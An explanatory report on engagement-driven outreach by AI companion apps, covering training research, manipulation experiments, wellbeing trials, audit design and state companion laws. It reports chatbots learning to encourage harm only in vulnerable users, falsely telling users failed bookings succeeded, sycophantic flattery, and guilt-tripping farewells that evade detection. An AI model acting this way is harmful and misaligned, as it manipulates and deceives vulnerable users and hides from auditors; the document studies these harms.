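The scheduler in the invented example singles out attached users by choosing whom to message. A language model can do something similar through what it writes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs, and some rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged the urge. The researchers called these users "gameable" and gave them background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist.

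Before training, the model almost never encouraged harm in this setting. After training, it encouraged harm with the gameable users and gave the others sensible advice, even when only 2% of users were gameable. The pattern also held when the descriptions did not call these users gullible, as long as there was some cue that correlated with their ratings. A companion app's stored memories would contain many such cues.

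The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety examples into the training had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better but sometimes backfired. In a separate test with a booking assistant, the model trained on unfiltered data learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. The model trained on filtered data learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to spot.

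Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the change. An auditor who reads conversations from randomly chosen users would also struggle to find it. If 2% of users get different treatment, the auditor needs to sample about 150 users for a 95% chance of including even one who does. The auditor would probably find the behaviour sooner by using test accounts that pose as lonely or dependent users.

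The study's main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers decided in advance what gameable users would reward, then showed that training produces that behaviour. A thumbs-up is also not the same as a return visit. Williams and colleagues argue that the problem extends to any feedback a system can influence by harmful means, which would include return visits, but they tested conversations of only one or two turns. Training over longer exchanges was too unstable to give clear results.

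On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that this, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much of the problem the ratings alone caused. In its first explanation, which a user reproduced on OpenAI's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

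OpenAI's release checks for the update did not include a test for sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off. The company released it because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. A companion operator that tests an "I miss you" message will see the same kind of result, a higher return rate within days, and may have nobody responsible for raising concerns like those of the expert testers.

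### Other explanations for clingy messages

A plaintive message doesn't prove that anyone trained the system for engagement. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible causes of such traits as hypotheses to test, including engagement targets, training data that already contains the trait, and a wish to make characters believable.

The simplest alternative explanation is imitation. People text each other "where are you?" and "I miss you", and a model trained on a great deal of human writing will produce such lines unprompted. Chai's chatbot had extra training on novels, which are full of longing. An operator can check this by running versions of the model from before and after engagement training on the same characters and chat histories, then counting the plaintive messages. If 5% of messages are plaintive in both versions, imitation is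 the likely source. If the share rises to 20%, engagement training has amplified the tendency. Meta could probably do this easily, since its team already tracks phrases such as "I feel like..." after each stage of training.

Even a clear rise may not come from the reward alone, because models also copy the conversation so far. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not favour them, but the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply during training. They concluded that the chatbot was picking up the habit from earlier turns and exaggerating it. A chatbot could pick up expressions of longing in the same way when a user writes affectionately, so the comparison should include some neutral chat histories.

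Role-play instructions may also cause jealous messages, especially on apps where users write the characters. Researchers can test this by swapping in a neutral character while keeping the model and the history the same. If the jealousy disappears, the prompt was responsible. Training still matters because it determines how closely the model follows a prompt. Meta cut the share of replies that broke a character's instructions from 26.6% to 5.8% over several versions, so a character written to be possessive is now more likely to act that way.

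Imitation and role-play can explain the wording of a message but not why it arrived on day three, because some rule or scheduler must have triggered it.

The most favourable explanation is that operators are trying to help. Duolingo's bandit does much the same job as the one in the invented example, but it measures success by completed lessons, which are what people downloaded the app for. For users who want a companion that gets in touch, a return visit may likewise be a fair measure of success. Alignerr's guidelines for Project Omni mention value for users alongside retention, and there is no reason to assume that the concern for users was insincere.

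An operator's decisions are easier to audit than its sincerity because they leave records. The informative records concern messages that brought people back even though other evidence suggested that they disliked or regretted it. An operator that puts users' benefit first should be able to name such a message that it withdrew. An operator that has measured only return visits can't know whether its messages help.

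Developers with good intentions can also train a system to maximise the wrong thing. Knox and colleagues distinguish between serving what a person wants now and serving what they want for themselves. Their example is giving a cigarette to someone who wants one but also wants to stop smoking. A scheduler that learns from whether people visit the same night can only serve what they want now.

### Changing what the system maximises

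If the training objective causes the problem, the obvious remedy is to change it. There are at least three ways to do this, and the invented example helps show where each might fail.

The operator could drop retention altogether by setting the value of a session to zero. Every message in the example would then lose $0.004, and the scheduler would send none. An operator that still wants outreach must put something else in the formula, and many of the obvious substitutes also reward retention. For example, rewarding taps on notifications rewards return visits, because each tap is a visit. Chai's results show the same problem in chatbot training, where a reward model that predicted only whether users would ask for another reply still raised retention by 24.7%.

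A company can also select for retention when it chooses which version to release. Meta's main reward came from annotators' judgements, but it also used A/B tests of engagement to help decide which models and training methods to keep. A rule against training on retention would need to cover those decisions too, and require the operator to disclose the results it used to make them.

A second option is to keep rewarding retention but subtract a penalty for messages to attached users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* allows negative rewards in the same framework, so the engineering should not be difficult. In the example, a penalty of $0.01 raises the cost of messaging the attached user to $0.014, which exceeds the gain of $0.012, so the system does not send the message. But a larger gain can outweigh the penalty. If the operator raises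 its subscription fee and a session becomes worth $0.12, the gain rises to $0.0144 and the messages resume.

The penalty also depends on the operator recognising which users are attached. Attached users whom its measure misses would keep their high lift without a penalty, so the scheduler would concentrate its messages on them. The training filter that Williams and colleagues tried had a similar weakness, because the booking assistant moved to behaviour that the filter let through. Some of the users who stop receiving messages will be lonely people who were glad of them. To apply the penalty, the operator must score every user's attachment, and a marketing team could use the same scores to find its best targets.

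The third option is to reward a message only if the user later endorses it. A week later, the company could ask, in its own name, "Were you glad to get this message?" Suppose the $0.10 counts only when a user came back because of the message and says yes. For the attached user, the expected gain is $0.012 times the share who say yes, which exceeds the $0.004 cost only if more than a third do. This option comes closest to separating people who had forgotten about the app from people who were trying to leave it.

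The survey's answers may be unreliable. If the company asks 1,000 people, 100 reply and 80 of them are glad they came back, the true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. Those who regretted coming back may be the least likely to respond. If the character asks the question itself, many users will say yes to be kind. A message may also deepen the attachment that leads someone to approve of it a week later. Once the survey becomes the training target, it has the weaknesses that Williams and colleagues describe in user feedback generally.

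Endorsement may therefore work better as a check kept outside training. The operator would train on whatever it likes, ask a random sample of recipients whether they welcome the messages, follow up with those who don't answer, and withdraw any type of message that too few people welcome. OpenAI adopted a comparable principle after the sycophancy episode, when it committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even if the A/B tests look good. The check is slower than counting visits, and it works only if someone has the authority to act on the results.

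A fixed limit, such as Meta's single follow-up, applies however valuable a session becomes. It reduces the number of messages, but a learned scheduler would still use its one permitted message on the users with the highest lift. To prevent that, a rule could require the operator to choose recipients without predicting their response, for instance by writing to everyone who has been silent for a week or to a random sample of them. In the invented example, writing to everyone loses $10 a day, so an operator under such a rule would probably send nothing.

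## Measuring what outreach does to users

An operator can tell within a day or two whether a user came back after a message. To find out whether the message caused the return, and whether the user was better off for returning, the operator has to do something harder and compare users who get messages with similar users who don't. The nearest published experiments test a slightly different moment, when a user says goodbye and the chatbot tries to keep them talking.

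### How chatbots respond to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* first checked how often users say goodbye, since many people close an app without a word. A search of three sets of conversations for 60 common farewells found them in 11.5% of conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing companion, 11.8% of those from an earlier experiment on loneliness, and 23.2% of those with Cleverbot, a chatbot dating from 2008. In long conversations the share passed 50%. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) gives the overall range as about 11% to 20%, a little lower at the top than the paper's figures.

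To test how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a character and then announced that they were leaving. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps, and two coders looked for manipulation in the replies. Replies were manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and 0% on Flourish. The most common tactic, in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

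Tangermann's *Harvard Research Uncovers the Emotional Tactics Behind AI Chatbots* puts the average at 43%, while a 2026 summary, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, says "over one-third". The counts for the individual apps give an average of 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies) without Flourish and 31% with it. Neither average is much use for judging a particular app, because the apps differ so widely.

The main experiment tested whether such replies keep people chatting. Each of 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4 for the study, and then sent a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five lines taken from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

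| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent after the goodbye | Messages sent after it | Intent to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hook: "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
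| Neediness: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

The last column comes from a separate experiment in which 1,137 people read a short goodbye exchange from an imaginary app and rated how they would respond.

The widely quoted 14-fold increase refers to messages sent after the hook, which rose from 0.23 to 3.60 per person. The hook kept people in the app about 82 seconds longer. It almost guarantees a reply, because anyone told there is "one more thing" will probably ask what it is. Still, all five lines kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did.

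### Curiosity, anger and the cost to the company

Participants also rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why the hook kept people chatting. Anger helped explain the extra messages in all five groups, but not the extra time, which is consistent with people telling the chatbot off and then leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase.

A follow-up with 1,160 people tested the hook alone. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but did not change enjoyment. It worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

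The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued past the goodbye. Participants repeated that they were leaving in three-quarters of them, and were polite about it in 43%. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed by the arm" offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". An operator that counted these exchanges as engagement would be including people who were trying to leave.

Some tactics also harm the company. Restraint and neediness raised participants' intention to quit from 46 to 70 or more and made them much more willing to criticise the app to others, while the hook did neither. De Freitas says in Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026) that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. Participants rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but apparently not by enough to put them off the app.

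An operator that watches complaints and cancellations would therefore have a reason to drop the needy lines and keep the hooks, which may make its outreach less clingy but no less effective at bringing people back. In Harvard Gazette, De Freitas advised companies to reconsider these tactics or at least consider "maybe only using some of them rather than others". These ratings are of an imaginary app, though, and people who say they would quit an app often keep using it.

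### Why an absent user may react differently

Someone who has just said goodbye still has the app open and can reply in a few seconds. A user who has been away for three days has to notice a notification, stop doing something else and open the app. The same message will probably get fewer absent users to respond, but a scheduler can send it to all of them and send it again the next day.

Jessie's users had also never talked to it before, and they said goodbye because they were instructed to. The researchers did not expect guilt to matter much after one short chat, but it may matter a lot more after six months. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had decided to delete Replika once her exam was over, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". Another spent her mornings swearing to her companion that she loved him, because he kept asking. People like these would read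 an "I miss you" message in light of their history with the companion, which a laboratory chat can't reproduce.

A user who says goodbye is saying they want to stop for now, so a reply that delays them goes against their wishes. Silence is a less clear sign of what the user wants, because they may have forgotten the app.

The experiments did not measure whether anyone came back later, and a message that prolongs a conversation could even make people less likely to return. Needy messages kept Jessie's users talking for an extra 26 seconds but made readers of the imaginary exchange much more inclined to quit. The same messages might bring some absent users back and prompt others to delete the app. The goodbye studies are most useful as a source of hypotheses, especially that a curiosity hook will bring back more people than a plea.

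### What four weeks with a chatbot does

If outreach works, users spend more time with the companion. Two large trials followed people for four weeks, long enough to give some idea of how time with a companion affects them.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran the first at the MIT Media Lab with OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or whatever the person liked).

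The differences between these groups were small, and a more human manner did not always increase dependence. With time spent held equal, people who used the expressive voice scored 0.03 lower on a four-point loneliness scale than those who used text, and 0.11 lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence. Personal conversations left people 0.03 points lonelier than open-ended ones but 0.06 points less dependent. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that people who were dependent at the start ended up less dependent with the expressive voice than with text.

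People who chatted longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. In the regression, each additional unit of daily time was associated with a change in score of 0.03 for loneliness, 0.10 for dependence and −0.05 for socialising. But participants chose how long to chat, and lonely people may simply have chatted more. Everyone in the trial also had to use a chatbot daily, so it cannot show what would have happened without that requirement.

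Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a bond with users. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed emotion and claimed experiences of its own. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday.

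The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one.

| Outcome | Effect of the relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended ("separation distress") | +6.0 points out of 100 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
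| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

Using a warmer chatbot for a month made people sadder to part from it and more eager to have another, but did not detectably improve their health. The interval for emotional health is narrow enough that a sizeable average benefit or harm is unlikely.

The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions also faded. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the others after the first session, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional topics. The first estimate rests on a one-sided test with a p-value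 of 0.025, and the pattern falls well short of a clinical diagnosis, so these estimates are better treated as a warning than as a rate of harm.

People became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot, and the most effusive version put them off. Similarly, in the goodbye experiments, the subtle hook worked better than the dramatic pleas. An auditor who looks only for extravagant messages may miss the most effective ones.

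Neither trial tested outreach to people who had stopped chatting, but both are relevant because an "I miss you" message appeals to the feeling that Kirk and colleagues measured, sadness at being apart. The trials' results also make it hard to accept a return visit as evidence that the user benefits.

Surveys of people who use companions by choice are harder to interpret. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and found that those with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to use it mainly for companionship. People with small networks also reported lower wellbeing, and companionship use did not seem to change that. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to lower wellbeing through reduced contact with other people. A randomised experiment by Jiang and colleagues provides stronger evidence on reduced contact. Chen and Hiniker cite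 it as finding that, for some groups, an AI relationship takes time and energy away from human ones.

### Evidence that being contacted can help

There is also decent evidence that companions make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. A 2026 review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describes experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief was temporary, though it appeared in both single sessions and a week-long study. It came largely from feeling heard. In a six-week study, college students with a wellbeing companion improved more than students without one.

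The same review reports that 3% of Replika users in one study said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own life. There was no control group for that figure, but a regulator considering a ban on outreach should still take it seriously. If a few users rely on a companion in a crisis, a well-timed message could matter a great deal to them.

In one comparison, daily texting with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer. However, the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions, so the difference may be due as much to the study's set-up as to chatbots themselves.

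In all these studies, people talked to a companion because they wanted to or because a researcher had asked them to. The case for outreach also depends on the companion doing more good when it starts the conversation. Wang and Ouyang (2025) come closest to that question in *Initiative Prompt by Design*, which examines a companion that adds prompts after its replies. They propose that the prompts affect loneliness in two ways. The prompts can strengthen the user's emotional attachment, but they can also feel intrusive, which may cancel some of the benefit. How intrusive they feel depends partly on the user's "locus of control", meaning how far people believe that they, rather than outside forces, determine what happens to them.

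These prompts arrive during a conversation, when the user is already paying attention. A notification at work can be more intrusive. But someone who spends most days alone may find notifications less intrusive than a busy person would and get more from them.

Outreach is probably easiest to justify for isolated and older people. A person who is low, forgetful or unsure of the technology may never open the app on the days when talking would help most. A daily check-in that they or their family have agreed to differs from a message that a scheduler sends because it predicts the message will bring the user back. Good results from an agreed check-in service would therefore not justify sending unrequested messages to everyone, and check-ins should not be shut down merely because unrequested messages caused harm.

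Some benefits of chatbots may not depend on prompting users to return. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) compared a single chatbot session with no session among people who had recently split up, and found a lasting reduction in distress. When one session is enough to help, a company has less justification for messaging the user afterwards.

### The missing experiment

The direct way to measure the effect of outreach is to withhold it from a randomly chosen holdout group and compare them with users who still receive it. Both groups keep the same companion, so any difference between them beyond chance comes from the messages. The following design would resolve most of the questions that the studies above leave open.

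1. **Choose the users when they go quiet.** The scheduler draws the group at the moment it would first send a message, for example on the third day of silence. Users who never go quiet get no outreach in either group, and including them would only blur the result.
2. **Assign people, not messages.** Someone who ignores a message on Monday may come back because of it on Thursday. If chance decided each message separately, Thursday's visit could land in the wrong column.
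3. **Add a third group if numbers allow.** These users get a plain reminder in the company's name. Comparing them with users who hear from the character separates the effect of being reminded from the effect of being missed.
4. **Leave everything else alone.** Reminders that users asked for and service notices continue for everyone. So does the companion itself, since some users grieve when an update merely changes its personality, as Boles reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026).
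5. **Run it for at least four weeks.** Kirk and colleagues saw most of the extra appeal fade over twenty sessions while separation distress grew. A test that stops after three days would catch the appeal and miss the distress.
6. **Count everyone in the group they were assigned to.** That includes people who switched off notifications or deleted the app, because the messages may be the reason they did.

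The operator should choose four outcomes in advance. Return is the share of users who open the app within seven days of the first message or, for the holdout group, of when that message would have been sent. Sleep-hour use is the time spent in the app between, say, 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. local time. Random assignment should spread users who work nights evenly between the groups. This measure would still be needed if night-time notifications were banned, because a message sent at noon can lead to a chat that runs past midnight.

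Measuring wellbeing requires a questionnaire. Kirk and colleagues used short, established scales for loneliness, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and an operator could use the same ones. The operator should send the survey only after the seven days are over, because the survey itself gives absent users a reason to open the app.

Regret can be compared between the two groups by asking all users whether they regret the time they spent on the app that week. Asking whether they were glad of a message wouldn't work, because the holdout group never got one.

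The overall regret rate can also hide how often the people brought back by messages regret returning. Suppose the holdout group, which gets no messages, and the messaged group each have 10,000 users. In the holdout group, 3,000 users return and 300 of them regret it, compared with 3,300 and 450 in the messaged group. Regret among returning users rises only from 10% to 13.6%, but the messages brought back 300 extra people and produced 150 extra regrets. If the messages did not change how the other 3,000 felt, half of the people they brought back regretted returning.

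### How many users it takes

The experiment needs enough users to tell a real effect from chance. The usual standard is 80% power, which means that if the effect is as large as the researchers assume, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting it. With the conventional 5% limit on false alarms, the number of users in each of two equal groups is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

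Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of users with the outcome in the two groups, and 7.85 is the constant for those two standards. If 30% return without messages and 33% with them, the bracket comes to 0.2100 + 0.2211 = 0.4311. Dividing by 0.03², or 0.0009, gives about 479, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 3,760 users per group.

Harm is rarer and takes more people to detect. Suppose the harm is using the app in the small hours on ten or more nights in a month, and outreach raises it from 2.0% of users to 2.5%. The same formula gives about 13,800 users per group. An experiment just large enough to show that messages bring people back would probably miss this increase.

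The average can also hide harm to a few users. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) points to earlier findings that the effects of companions vary substantially with age, attachment style and patterns of use. If one silent user in ten is strongly attached, and outreach doubles the rate of harm among them from 2% to 4% while leaving everyone else unaffected, the rate across all silent users rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

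| What the experiment looks for | Without outreach | With outreach | Users per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people returning | 30% | 33% | 3,760 |
| More harm across all silent users | 2.0% | 2.5% | 13,800 |
| Doubled harm among attached users, measured across everyone | 2.0% | 2.2% | 80,700 |
| The same harm, measured among attached users only | 2.0% | 4.0% | 1,140 attached users |

If one in ten silent users is attached, finding 1,140 attached users takes about 11,400 silent users per group, a seventh of the number needed to detect the same harm in the overall average. To analyze attached users separately, the operator has to decide before the experiment who counts as attached, using only what it knew about each user before the first message. If it chooses the subgroups afterwards, it can keep looking until one shows the result it wants.

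Questionnaires need fewer people, but most people don't answer them. Detecting a change in wellbeing of a tenth of a standard deviation takes about 1,570 answers per group. If one user in five replies, the company has to ask about 7,850 users per group. The outreach messages may also affect who replies, so the company should follow up with a random sample of those who don't.

An operator reluctant to stop messaging half of its silent users can use a smaller holdout group. If only 5% go without messages, detecting the change from 30% to 33% takes about 1,930 users in the holdout group and 36,700 in the group that still gets them. That is a small fraction of Character.AI's roughly 20 million monthly users. Seewa AI, with nearly 400, could not run the experiment, so a rule that required one would need to exempt services of that size or let them pool their results.

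### Why operators can run it and outsiders can't

The operator controls the scheduler, so it can switch off outreach for a random set of users with a few lines of code. Its servers already record who returns and at what hour. Companies in this business also regularly run experiments. Chai tested its reward models on at least 10,000 users per group, which is more than enough to measure return and not far short of the sample size given by the harm calculation.

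An outside researcher can't control an app's message scheduler. Test accounts show what the app sends, but they can't be used to measure wellbeing or regret. Volunteers can, but they are expensive to recruit and follow. The breakup trial aimed for 220 people, and Kirk and colleagues' main trial had 2,028. The return comparison alone needs 7,520 people who have stopped using the same app. Volunteers who have agreed to answer a researcher's questions about the app every week also differ from people who have simply stopped using it.

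Kirk and colleagues avoided the problem of access by building their own chatbot, which gave them full control over its personality. But experiments with it can't show how Replika's or Linky's messages affect people who have used those apps for a year. Researchers could ask a random half of a group of volunteers to turn off a companion's notifications, much as a trial with gamblers did for betting messages. The volunteers would know which group they were in, though. Some would also leave the notifications on, perhaps quite a few on an app like Linky, where turning them off is awkward.

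An operator has reasons not to measure regret. It can learn how much money the messages make by testing return visits, while asking users about regret can only produce a figure that a regulator or a claimant's lawyer may later request. An operator could also run the experiment and publish only the favorable results. Registering the four outcomes publicly beforehand and giving an independent analyst the data on individual users would make selective publication harder.

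Ethical objections to the experiment depend on what one expects it to find. If outreach mostly harms people, the holdout group is better off, and everyone else gets the messages they would have received anyway. If it mostly helps, the operator is withholding something useful from lonely people for a month. An independent monitor could check the results partway through and stop the experiment early if either group is clearly doing worse. Check-ins that users have asked for should continue throughout, to protect most of the people likely to miss them.

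## What companion laws already forbid operators to send

In 2026, Washington, Oregon and California passed laws that limit how a companion AI may bring users back or keep them talking. The limits protect only minors and will take effect on 1 January 2027 in Washington and Oregon and on 1 July 2027 in California. China has had national rules since July 2026. In Europe, operators mostly face general laws on manipulation, unfair selling and marketing messages.

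### Washington's ban on prompting minors to return

Washington's House Bill 2225 has the plainest rule on outreach. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on 24 March 2026, and BakerHostetler's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) rates its protections as stronger than those California, New York and Oregon had passed by then. The final text, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), lists eight "manipulative engagement techniques" that operators must take reasonable measures to prohibit. The first is "Reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship". Another is making statements designed to discourage breaks or suggest that the minor needs to return frequently.

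The first rule, on returning, applies whatever the user did beforehand. A separate rule against simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment applies only after a user indicates a wish to end a conversation, use the app less or delete the account. This rule covers a guilt-inducing reply to a goodbye. Someone who just stops writing has not clearly indicated any of these wishes, so "I miss you" on the third day of silence falls under the first rule.

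The words "for emotional support or companionship" make it unclear whether the law covers some messages. "Your daily coins are waiting" prompts a user to return for coins, and the Maestro's question about soundtracks falls somewhere between that and an appeal to companionship. The list of techniques is not exhaustive, so a court could decide that an unlisted one also counts if it causes the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with the user.

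The limits apply when the operator knows that a user is under 18 or when the chatbot is "directed to minors". The law does not define that phrase. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, a chart for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, that the law also gives no agency the power to clarify it.

"Reasonable measures" means that an operator is not automatically liable for every forbidden message. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225*, as introduced, would have required operators to prohibit the techniques outright, but legislators later softened this. The final text doesn't define which measures are reasonable, but it probably matters which part of the system produced the message. If a language model occasionally writes "come back soon, I'm lonely" despite filters and testing, the operator has a decent defence. If an employee wrote a rule that sends "I miss you"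 to every account after three days, including accounts known to belong to minors, the operator could easily have prevented the messages.

The law makes each violation an unfair or deceptive act under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, which both the attorney general and private individuals can enforce. It has no separate section on lawsuits, so a private claimant has to meet that Act's requirement to show injury to business or property. Distress alone would not be enough, but parents whose child bought a subscription after a forbidden message would have a better case. The law also sets no fixed sum per violation, which Gluck thinks may give people less incentive to sue than the California and Oregon laws do.

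### What California requires now, and from July 2027

California's first companion law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. For users they know to be minors, operators must also send a reminder to take a break at least every three hours and have measures against sexually explicit material.

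SB 243 does not restrict outreach or pressure to stay. Early drafts would have required reasonable steps to stop companions from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns companies that already comply with SB 243 not to assume they will satisfy the two newer laws.

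SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, succeeds SB 243 and replaces its rules for minors with a much longer list. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026. The chaptered text (the version filed as law), which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires any operator that admits children to disable push notifications for them by default. Only a parent can turn them on, and if no parent's account is linked to the child's, they stay off.

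Summaries of earlier versions are misleading on this point. The final law requires notifications to be off all day, but on 1 July 2026, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) described a ban on push notifications "during specified hours". A product team that relied on that analysis would have turned notifications off only at night.

The default covers every push notification, including a reminder the child asked for, but it does not mention email or text messages. It would not cover an email like Seewa AI's, though the law's separate rules on what a companion may say would still apply.

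One of those rules requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a companion from "suggesting the child needs to return frequently". This is narrower than Washington's rule, because a single message after a week of silence may prompt a return without suggesting that the child needs to come back often. Other rules in the same list may still cover the message, since they require the same measures to prevent a companion from claiming to be capable of emotion, simulating romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or claiming a special understanding of the child. "I miss you" is fairly clearly a claim to have an emotion.

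Adam's Law also limits the data operators can use for unsolicited messages to children. By default, a companion may not carry a child's earlier conversations into new ones, which rules out messages such as "is your boss still annoying you?" Operators may use personal information from a child's chats only for a few purposes, such as providing a service the child requested or keeping users safe. An operator would find it hard to justify on these grounds a scheduler that analyzes a child's late-night chats to predict which message will bring the child back, but might argue that the messages are part of the service.

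Some adults will also benefit from the protections for children. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that an operator must either determine every user's age or apply those protections to everyone. Under the second option, an adult's notifications stay off until the operator actually knows that the user is not a child. An operator that keeps children out only has to check ages and publicly describe how it does so.

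Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California will apparently have neither the old rules nor most of the new ones. The gap doesn't affect outreach, which the old rules never covered.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. An operator that carelessly left notifications on for 2,000 children could face a penalty of up to $10 million. A family can sue only over actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. One unwanted greeting would rarely qualify, so most enforcement on outreach will probably fall to prosecutors.

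### Rewards and engagement in the other states

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) comes closest to a gambling rule. An operator that knows or has grounds to think a user is under 18 must take reasonable measures to prevent the companion from delivering "a system of rewards or affirmations" intended to reinforce behaviour or maximise time spent with it. The rule covers rewards given "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", so it includes fixed rewards such as the coins Linky and Paradot give for each day's first visit, although Gluck summarises it as a rule on variable rewards. An operator could still argue that the app, not the companion, gives out the coins.

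Like Washington, Oregon forbids unsolicited messages of simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment only when they respond to a user who indicates a wish to stop or cut down. Oregon has no equivalent of Washington's rule against prompting users to return. A minor or adult who suffers an injury can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If each of 30 daily messages counted as a violation, statutory damages would total $30,000.

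Oregon's law counts a system as a companion only if its design includes all three listed behaviours, one of which is asking unprompted questions on emotional topics. "Where have you been?" is arguably such a question. An operator that removed every question like this might therefore fall outside the law, including its requirement to have a suicide protocol.

Colorado requires operators to take reasonable measures against "formulating, structuring, or optimizing a response that simulates emotional dependence" in conversations with minors, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The word "response" may exclude unsolicited messages, since they don't answer something the user has just written. The state's attorney general has proposed factors for judging whether measures are reasonable, and these may influence courts elsewhere.

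Connecticut forbids offering a companion to minors at all if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. California's governor vetoed a bill based on the same idea in 2025. Under such a law, good filters would not be a defence if it was still foreseeable that the companion could produce the forbidden behaviour.

Tobey and colleagues counted twelve states with companion laws on 1 September 2026. All twelve require disclosure and a crisis protocol. Ten add duties for minors, which generally include measures against manipulative engagement, such as offering points or rewards. SB 243 is an exception.

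| Law | In force | Limits relevant to outreach |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Since 1 January 2026 | None |
| New York | Already in force | No added duties for minors |
| Hawaii | Already in force | Added duties for minors |
| Washington | 1 January 2027 | Minors: no prompting to return for support or companionship |
| Oregon | 1 January 2027 | Minors: no reward systems, no guilt when they try to leave |
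| California, Adam's Law | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Minors: push notifications off, no suggestion that they need to return frequently |
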